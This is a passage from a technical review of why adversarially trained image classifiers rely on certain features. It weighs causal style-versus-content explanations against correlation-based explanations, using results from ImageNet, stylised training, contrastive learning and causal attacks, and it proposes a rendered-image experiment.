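In the analysis, $\ell_\infty$ perturbations improved test accuracy when the non-causal feature was moderately correlated with the label, over a broad range of separabilities. They also improved it when the correlation was strong and the causal feature was easier to separate than the non-causal one. When the correlation was strong but the non-causal feature was easier to separate, both $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ perturbations could reduce test accuracy.

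A simplified calculation with a linear discriminant, a standard classifier for Gaussian classes, reproduces this pattern. Let the causal feature average $\mu_1$ in the positive class. The non-causal feature averages $\mu_2$ in positive images where it matches the label and $-\mu_2$ in the rest, so its overall average is $(2\zeta - 1)\mu_2$. The classifier weights each feature by its average divided by its variance within the class. An $\ell_\infty$ perturbation subtracts $\epsilon$ from both averages and leaves the variances alone. The weight on the non-causal feature, relative to the weight on the causal one, is then proportional to

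$$\frac{(2\zeta - 1)\mu_2 - \epsilon}{\mu_1 - \epsilon}$$

Subtracting the same amount from both averages removes a larger fraction of the smaller one. If $\mu_1 = \mu_2 = 2$ and $\zeta = 0.75$, the causal average is 2 and the non-causal average is 1, and a perturbation of 0.1 lowers the ratio of non-causal to causal from 0.5 to 0.47. If instead $\mu_2 = 3$ and $\zeta = 0.95$, the non-causal average is 2.7, and the same perturbation raises the ratio from 1.35 to 1.37.

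An $\ell_2$ attacker instead changes each feature in proportion to its weight. The non-causal feature varies more within a class because it sometimes points to the wrong class, so its weight is small relative to its average. The attack therefore removes a smaller fraction of that average, and adversarial training makes the model rely on the feature more.

This may explain why $\ell_\infty$ training had such mixed effects on the ImageNet networks. It does not support the causal account, because the direction of the change depends on each feature's strength. If the causal feature had the smaller average, the same perturbation would reduce reliance on it.

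The evidence is also limited to linear classifiers and two-dimensional artificial data. The theoretical comparisons use a perturbation of only 0.01. Wang, Pan and Wang confirmed the pattern with standard adversarial training, which updates the perturbations at every step, but only on the same kind of data. Applying their conditions to photographs would require measuring separability, which they say is difficult.

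Two other papers report that unusual forms of adversarial training can reduce reliance on non-causal features. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Adversarial Training with Structured Priors* (2022) analyses training with one perturbation for each domain, or source of data. Under ordinary training, a bound on how quickly a classifier stops using a non-causal feature gets worse as the feature's correlation with the label strengthens. With a perturbation for each domain, the bound need not get steadily worse. This suggests that the classifier relies less on the feature, but a better bound is weaker evidence than a measured reduction in reliance.

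*Adversarial LassoNet* (2026) adds adversarial perturbations to a method that selects a small set of input features. It tests the method on coloured handwritten digits, where colour predicts the label in training but the correlation later changes. The perturbations improved accuracy after the change, and the improvement did not come from selecting more features. This is a counterexample to the idea that adversarial training always increases reliance on non-causal features, although selecting pixels for digits is much simpler than recognising objects in photographs.

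### What robust networks stop using

The correlation account predicts that adversarial training specifically removes fragile features. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tested this in a small network, choosing in advance which features would be fragile. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has hidden values by overlapping their representations. The network had to compress 100 features into 20 hidden values and then reconstruct them.

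He multiplied 30 randomly chosen features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2, so that a perturbation could easily swamp the smaller ones. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly those 70 features at each of four levels of sparsity (how rarely each feature is active). The ordinary network kept all 100 at the two highest levels.

The match is striking, but the design makes it easy to obtain. The attack's limit was 10% of the average length of an input. At the highest sparsity, this is roughly 0.9, more than four times the largest value a small feature could take. The network could not reconstruct such features under attack, and dropping them added little to the squared error.

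The experiment also has no class labels. Each feature is its own target, so the features have no usefulness as Ilyas and colleagues defined it, and none is more causal than another. The experiment supports the claim that size alone can determine what adversarial training removes. Elimadi describes his robust and non-robust features as an approximation and says the idea needs testing in real networks.

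For real photographs, the comparison of ordinary and robust networks in *Natural Jammers* offers a test on unmodified ImageNet images. If adversarial training removed misleading non-causal cues and kept the causal ones, stronger training might be expected to correct more of the ordinary network's mistakes. The opposite happened for a ResNet-50 trained against $\ell_2$ attacks:

| Training limit | Only the robust network is right | Only the ordinary network is right |
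|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.63% | 7.61% |
| 1 | 4.28% | 10.00% |
| 3 | 3.61% | 16.93% |

Stronger adversarial training corrected slightly fewer mistakes and introduced many more. This fits the view that adversarial training removes fragile information whether that information helps or misleads. The result is not decisive, because adversarial training may also make learning harder in other ways. Two ordinary networks would also disagree on some images, so robustness may not explain all of the roughly 4% in the middle column.

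One result in *Natural Jammers* does suggest, as the paper notes, that many misleading cues lie near the image's border or in the object's surroundings. Zooming in on the centre of an image, which removes its border, corrected some of the ordinary network's mistakes on images that the robust network had got right. On images that only the ordinary network had got right, zooming in reduced its accuracy.

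Other results in the same study make that explanation less certain. Removing just 2% of the edge pixels took 738 of the 2,140 images out of the group that only the robust network got right and brought in 873 new ones, so the group grew. A crop that removed only harmful backgrounds should have made it smaller. Some of the improvement from zooming in was also inevitable, as with blurring.

Another experiment transplanted the fine detail of these images onto images that both networks classified correctly. The ordinary network then repeated the wrong answer it had given for the original image in only 0.17% of cases. Taking an image apart and reassembling it brought back the wrong answer 99.9% of the time, so the processing itself was not responsible for the low rate. The fine detail apparently misleads the network only in combination with the larger structure of its own image. This makes it hard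 to describe either as a separate style variable that could accompany any object or as a separate non-robust feature.

### Two meanings of "spurious"

A defender of the causal account can reply that it does not cover large backgrounds, because Zhang and colleagues consider only small perturbations. Adversarial training might remove a network's reliance on faint non-causal patterns while increasing its reliance on large ones. Moayeri and colleagues partly concede this, noting that the features they studied may differ from those that earlier researchers blamed for adversarial vulnerability.

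Both sides call their features "spurious", but they mean different things. Moayeri and colleagues mean features of any size that correlate with the label but are irrelevant to the true labelling. Others mean fragile patterns that people cannot see. *Natural Jammers*, for example, puts an image in its "Spurious Set" when the ordinary network classifies it correctly and the robust one does not. An ordinary network could succeed on such an image by using the fine texture of an animal's fur, which is causal. A feature can be spurious in either sense but not the other, as the earlier examples of fine fur and large backgrounds showed.

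The reply is also narrower than the argument Zhang and colleagues published. They rule out large changes of style during an attack, but the style itself can still take up much of the image. On their argument, a network that associates grass with dogs should be vulnerable even if the grass fills half the picture.

The causal account needs its own way to identify in advance which styles matter if it is to exclude large backgrounds without using the correlation account's test of fragility. Tang and colleagues offer a criterion that does not mention attacks. They say any pattern that occurs with a label can act as a confounder, and most such patterns are imperceptible, such as local textures, small edges and faint shadows. They expect these patterns to be local and unevenly distributed across the image, and causal features to form consistent structures.

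Someone could apply this criterion to a photograph before running an attack, so it partly answers the charge of circularity. But it does not separate causal features from non-causal ones. The texture of a dog's fur is as local as that of the grass, and the overall green of a lawn is not local. The criterion would therefore select much the same features as fragility does.

A narrower version of the account could attribute vulnerability only to features that are both fragile and non-causal. It would predict that a robust network stops using the faint texture of grass but keeps using the fine texture of fur. The tests on whole backgrounds do not refute this prediction, but the noise test on RIVAL10 gives some indirect evidence against it. If networks had stopped using only faint background patterns, they should have become relatively more sensitive to the object, but they became relatively less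 sensitive to it. However, greater reliance on large backgrounds could have outweighed the expected effect. Noise covering a whole region also disturbs coarse and fine features together, so the test cannot show whether the networks stopped using the fur.

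## Whether randomising style in the training data protects a classifier

Data augmentation can test the causal accounts without using adversarial examples in training. Randomising an image's style while preserving its content is an intervention on style. If networks are vulnerable because they rely on style, training on such images should make them harder to attack. Tang and colleagues' confounder graph implies this prediction directly. The content-and-style graph does not, but Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that reliance on style causes the vulnerability suggests the same prediction.

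The correlation account predicts protection only if the augmentation stops features that the permitted perturbations can reverse from predicting the label, whether those features belong to the animal or to the grass. Randomising a large background could even do harm. In the earlier example with faint fur and a large background, redrawing the backgrounds would push a network from the robust background feature towards the fragile fur feature.

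### A separate variable for manipulations

Deep CAMA, the model in *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks*, builds manipulations into its causal graph. The image $X$ has three independent causes: the label $Y$, a manipulation $M$ such as a shift or a rotation, and a variable $Z$ for everything else, such as a person's handwriting. $M$ covers the causes that someone could change artificially. The model is therefore

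$$p_\theta(x, y, z, m) = p(y)\,p(z)\,p(m)\,p_\theta(x \mid y, z, m)$$

One network generates an image from the three causes. A second estimates the manipulation from the image, and a third estimates $Z$ from the image, the label and the manipulation.

For unmanipulated training images, the model sets $do(m = 0)$ and learns how label and handwriting produce a normal digit. No arrow leads into $M$, so this is the same as conditioning on $m = 0$, as the 2020 meta-review observed. If the training data also includes manipulated images, the model estimates $M$ for each one, and nobody has to record which manipulation it was.

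To classify an image, deep CAMA estimates how probable the image would be under each label, then applies Bayes' rule. It can also adapt to a new manipulation by using unlabelled test images to fine-tune only the parts of its networks that handle $M$. The other parts stay fixed because, in the causal model, shifting a digit should not change how its label or the writer's handwriting affects the image.

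The experiments on shifted digits show why this might help. An ordinary network trained on vertically shifted digits did worse on horizontally shifted ones than a network trained only on centred digits. Deep CAMA trained on one kind of shift kept its accuracy on the other. When trained only on centred digits and not fine-tuned, it was only slightly better than an ordinary network on vertical shifts. Fine-tuning accounted for most of its advantage, and 1% of the shifted test images was enough. Most of the "unseen" manipulations were therefore absent from the training data but present, without labels, in the data used for fine-tuning before the final test.

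Deep CAMA also resisted gradient attacks better than an ordinary network. On handwritten digits, fine-tuning added another 20 to 40 points of accuracy under attack. On a two-class task with CIFAR-10's aeroplanes and frogs, it added 5 to 8 points, but did not help against PGD with a limit of 0.2. Deep CAMA classified 88.85% of the unmodified aeroplanes and frogs correctly, compared with 95.60% for an ordinary network.

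These gains are weak evidence for the causal graph. In the two-class experiment, the researchers scored the attacked images before and after fine-tuning, apparently without attacking the tuned model again, as an attacker who knew about the fine-tuning would. The paper also acknowledges that its design excludes gradient attacks, because they depend on the label and the attacked network, and the graph has no arrows from either to $M$. The model's robustness to PGD, a gradient attack, therefore does not follow from the graph. It may come from using a generative classifier, since earlier ones had also resisted attacks.

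An experiment with synthetic tables of measurements comes closer to testing whether the arrows in the causal graph matter. The target variable had ten children (variables it affects) and five co-parents (other causes of those children). Deep CAMA became less robust when the researchers deliberately gave it a graph that treated some children as co-parents. With a few such mistakes it still beat an ordinary network, but with more it became much less robust. Getting the arrows right mattered here, which nobody has shown for the image defences. But the researchers generated these data from a known graph, which nobody has for photographs.

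### Replacing textures with paintings

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, randomised texture on a much larger scale. They used style transfer to repaint every ImageNet photograph with the textures of a painting chosen at random from a set of 79,434. The objects mostly keep their shapes, but local texture no longer predicts the class well. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels included the right class in its top five predictions for 70.0% of ordinary images and 10.0% of stylised ones.

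Stylised training removes textures whatever their causal role, so it is not quite an intervention on style as the causal graphs define it. Restyling an image of an elephant replaces the texture of the animal's skin as well as that of the grass around it. If fragile textures were the main source of vulnerability, both accounts would therefore predict that stylised training helps.

Randomising style in the training data changes which features a network uses. Geirhos and colleagues tested networks on images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 22% of an ordinary ResNet-50's answers matched the shape. This rose to 81% after training on images with randomised style, compared with 95.9% for people. The network trained on these images was less accurate on ordinary photographs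 (60.18% compared with 76.13%), but it was more robust to noise, reduced contrast and every other distortion in the study except blurring.

These distortions are corruptions, which damage an image without regard to the classifier, so greater robustness to them is poor evidence of greater robustness to adversarial attacks.

Even where stylised training improves robustness to corruptions, the shift towards shape may not be the reason. *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) concludes that stylising works because it is a strong form of augmentation, and that the preference for shape is mostly a by-product. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) likewise treats the claim that more shape bias brings more robustness as only a hypothesis. A network trained on stylised images also still encodes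 texture. *Frustratingly Simple Domain Generalization via Image Stylization* (2020) found that stylised training raised shape accuracy substantially and lowered texture accuracy only marginally. The paper suggests that the last layer may learn not to use texture that the rest of the network still represents.

### Stylised networks under attack

In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) compared 48 ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways. Some were trained on stylised images, some with other augmentations or contrastive learning, and some adversarially. They attacked every network with 40-step PGD, using an $\ell_\infty$ limit of only 0.5/255 because networks without adversarial training are so easy to attack.

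The ordinary network kept 18.39% accuracy under attack. Adversarial training with an $\ell_2$ limit of just 0.01 raised this to 30.56%, and larger limits raised it as high as 64.37%. The most accurate networks under attack were all adversarially trained. Among the other networks, those that relied more on shape were not reliably more accurate under attack. Accuracy under attack was also unrelated to accuracy on most of the other benchmarks, which included corruptions and sketches.

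This counts against the forecast that randomising style protects a network much as adversarial training does, but it doesn't rule out a small benefit. The tiny limit also complicates the comparison, because many attacks that succeed at such limits may exploit bugs, as Crawford and colleagues found on CIFAR-10.

The correlation account can plausibly explain why stylising helps so little. Attacks on ImageNet networks mostly alter fine detail, and a network that favours shape can still use fine detail. When Gavrikov and Keuper removed fine detail from the test images, the network trained on stylised images kept 56% of its usual accuracy and the ordinary one 63%, averaged over several filter strengths. Stylising apparently changed which textures predict the label without making the network depend on coarser features. A direct test would measure whether the fragile features in stylised images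 are still useful, for instance by repeating the permuted-label experiment on those images.

Making a network robust through adversarial training makes it rely more on shape, although training it to rely on shape does not seem to make it robust. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) reports that adversarially trained networks prefer shape and do better than ordinary ones on stylised images and silhouettes. Someone who looked only at adversarially trained networks could easily mistake this for evidence that shape provides the protection.

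### When augmentation provably isolates content

Contrastive learning, which trains an encoder to give altered copies of an image similar outputs, provides a more formal version of the causal argument. Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, treat each copy as a counterfactual, meaning the image that would have resulted if only the style had been different. Their graph lets content affect style, but not the reverse. An augmentation replaces the mechanism that produces style and leaves content unchanged.

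They prove that an encoder $g$ isolates content if it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert g(x) - g(\tilde{x}) \rVert_2^2\big] - H(g(x))$$

where $x$ is an image and $\tilde{x}$ its altered copy. The first term penalises different outputs for the two. $H$ is the entropy of the outputs, which is high when they are spread out, so the second term stops the encoder from giving every image the same output. The best encoder then keeps all the information about content and none about style.

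The proof requires that images depend smoothly on content and style, and that each image determines both. Essentially every combination of content and style must be possible, and each style variable must have some chance of changing. The encoder must also have exactly as many outputs as there are content variables, and the result holds only with unlimited data.

"Content" here means whatever the augmentation leaves unchanged, and this may not determine the label. Von Kügelgen and colleagues show this with Causal3DIdent, a set of rendered images of seven classes of object with a known causal graph. When small crops were the only augmentation, the encoder captured the background colour perfectly but scored 0.14 on the object's class, no better than guessing. Adding colour distortion reversed this, with scores of 1.00 for the class and 0.02 for the background colour. Choosing the right augmentation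 therefore requires knowing in advance which features matter.

Even perfect isolation of content would not guarantee robustness. Suppose an image has one pixel that shows content, one that shows style, and one that is always 0. An encoder that returns the content pixel plus 50 times the constant pixel recovers the content exactly in every natural image, but an attacker who changes the constant pixel by 0.1 changes the output by 5. The theorem covers only images that some combination of content and style can produce, and most adversarial perturbations probably lead outside that set. The content itself can also be fragile. An encoder that perfectly isolates faint fur is still easy to attack by changing the fur.

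The available attack results are consistent with this. A direct attack on the classification loss reduced the accuracy of Li and colleagues' contrastive encoder and its classifier to almost zero. This result is compatible with the theorem, but it contradicts the idea that an augmentation which separates content from style is enough to protect a classifier.

Contrastive learning can also discard content. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, prove that one encoder can reach the lowest possible contrastive loss while ignoring a given feature, and another can reach the same loss while using it. In their proof, a single feature can determine the encoder's whole output, so the encoder can minimise the loss without using the others. Von Kügelgen and colleagues avoid this by giving the encoder's output the same number of dimensions as the content.

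Robinson and colleagues trained 33 encoders on Trifeature, a set of artificial images that vary in colour, shape and texture. Encoders with a lower loss tended to make fewer mistakes about colour but more about shape and texture. The features an encoder learns therefore depend partly on how easy they are to learn, which the causal graph does not include.

### Generated images in adversarial training

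Some of the best results come from combining adversarial training with images from a generative model. Such images improved Luo and colleagues' defence far more than its causal correction did.

A generator trained on ordinary photographs learns to put cows on grass because that is where cows usually appear in the photographs. Its images add variety, but they don't break the link between background and label. The confounder graph therefore gives no reason to expect such a large gain, although it does not rule one out. The correlation account does give a reason, because it implies that robust training needs more examples. But researchers already knew that in 2019, so the gain is not a new prediction.

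Researchers could test the causal account by generating two equally large sets of images, one showing animals against their usual backgrounds and the other against random ones. If breaking the link between animal and background matters, adversarial training on the random backgrounds should give higher robust accuracy. The correlation account predicts little benefit unless the backgrounds contain fragile features that the network would otherwise use, and adversarial training already discourages the use of such features.

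### Attacks on the causes of an image

Causal arrows are more useful for describing changes that a small perturbation set leaves out. In *Where and How to Attack?*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2023) give the example of a bank that scores loan applicants. An attacker who raises an applicant's income without changing the debt-to-income ratio creates an impossible applicant. Their method, CADE, changes a cause and then computes its effects.

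They explain the idea with a linear model. With every coefficient and noise variance set to 1, it is

$$y = x_1 + u_y, \qquad x_2 = x_3 + y + u_2$$

where $u_y$ and $u_2$ are independent noise. The target $y$ affects $x_2$, and $x_3$ is a co-parent because it affects $x_2$ too. The best linear predictor of $y$ is

$$\hat{y} = 0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 - 0.5x_3$$

Raising $x_2$ directly by 1 raises the prediction by 0.5, although $y$ stays the same. Raising $x_3$ by 1 also raises $x_2$ by 1, and the two effects on the prediction cancel. An attack through the co-parent, $x_3$, should therefore fail.

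That forecast assumes that $x_3$ affects $x_2$. Suppose instead that it does not, and that a hidden variable sets the value of $x_3$ and contributes the same amount to $x_2$. The data and the best predictor would be identical, but raising $x_3$ would now leave $x_2$ unchanged and lower the prediction by 0.5. Someone who had only the correlations could not tell which result to expect.

Cai and colleagues tested the idea on artificial pictures of a pendulum, a light and a shadow, using networks trained to estimate the pendulum's angle. The shadow depends on the angles of both the pendulum and the light, so the light is a co-parent. CADE estimates these variables from a picture, changes one, works out the consequences, and generates a new picture. The researchers developed attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 and tried them on an adversarially trained one. PGD succeeded on 0.3% of images, while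 CADE succeeded on 96.3% when it changed the shadow's length and 72.8% when it changed the light.

The ranking fits the theory, since changing the shadow alone breaks its relation to the pendulum while changing the light does not. But under the theory, changing the light should not have fooled the network at all, and it did. Cai and colleagues suggest that the search exploited other weaknesses of the network and that the redrawn pictures were imperfect. Both explanations are plausible, but the exact prediction still failed on images. It held on synthetic measurements, where changing a co-parent had no effect.

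Moving a shadow can turn dark pixels light, a change far larger than the usual limit of 8/255, so adversarial training within that limit gives no reason to expect protection against it. The correlation account implies the same, and its definitions allow any perturbation set, including one that contains moved shadows. But someone has to specify which pictures belong to that set, and if the attacker moves the light, this requires knowing that the shadow will move too. The causal graph supplies that knowledge, which correlations in the original pictures cannot, although it does not explain why tiny perturbations work.

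### A test with rendered images

Rendered images let an experimenter vary a feature's causal role separately from its size. Causal3DIdent would be a good starting point. In its causal graph, a hare's colour depends on the background and the lighting, so what looks like a trait of the animal is partly an effect of its surroundings.

Suppose each picture shows one of two species, with one pattern on the animal's coat and another on the ground. Each pattern matches the species in 90% of pictures. In a "habitat" world, the species determines the coat pattern and the place determines the ground pattern. In a "camouflage" world, the place determines the coat pattern, and the species determines the ground pattern through the tracks it leaves. If the probabilities match, both worlds produce the same pictures with the same labels, and ordinary training produces equally vulnerable networks.

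The experimenters would then render new training pictures with the place chosen at random, letting that choice have its usual effects. The ground pattern would stop predicting the species in the habitat world, and the coat pattern would stop predicting it in the camouflage world. Nobody could tell from the original pictures which would happen, so making this forecast requires knowing which way the causal arrows point.

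The effect on attacks should depend on the patterns' contrast. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 8/255 can reverse a faint pattern that adds or subtracts 4/255, but not a strong one that adds or subtracts 32/255. Before randomising the place, the experimenters should check that the network uses both patterns rather than the animal's shape alone.

| What determines the pattern | Contrast | Correlation account: can attacks still use it once the place is random? | If small perturbations work only through style |
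|---|---|---|---|
| Species | Faint | Yes | No |
| Species | Strong | No | No |
| Place | Faint | No | No |
| Place | Strong | No | No |

The causal and correlation-based accounts make different predictions about a faint pattern that the species determines. If attacks still work by changing that pattern after place has been randomised in the training data, content can be a source of vulnerability.

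The original pictures also test the claim that small perturbations work only through style. Suppose an attack on the original network works by reversing the faint coat pattern. Training in the habitat world would produce the same network, but there the pattern comes from the species and so counts as content. If the attack instead works through the ground pattern, the camouflage world provides the same counterexample. Either way, the claim would be false in at least one of the worlds. Its defenders could still say that it holds for real photographs, but they would have to show that the fragile patterns there come mostly from style.
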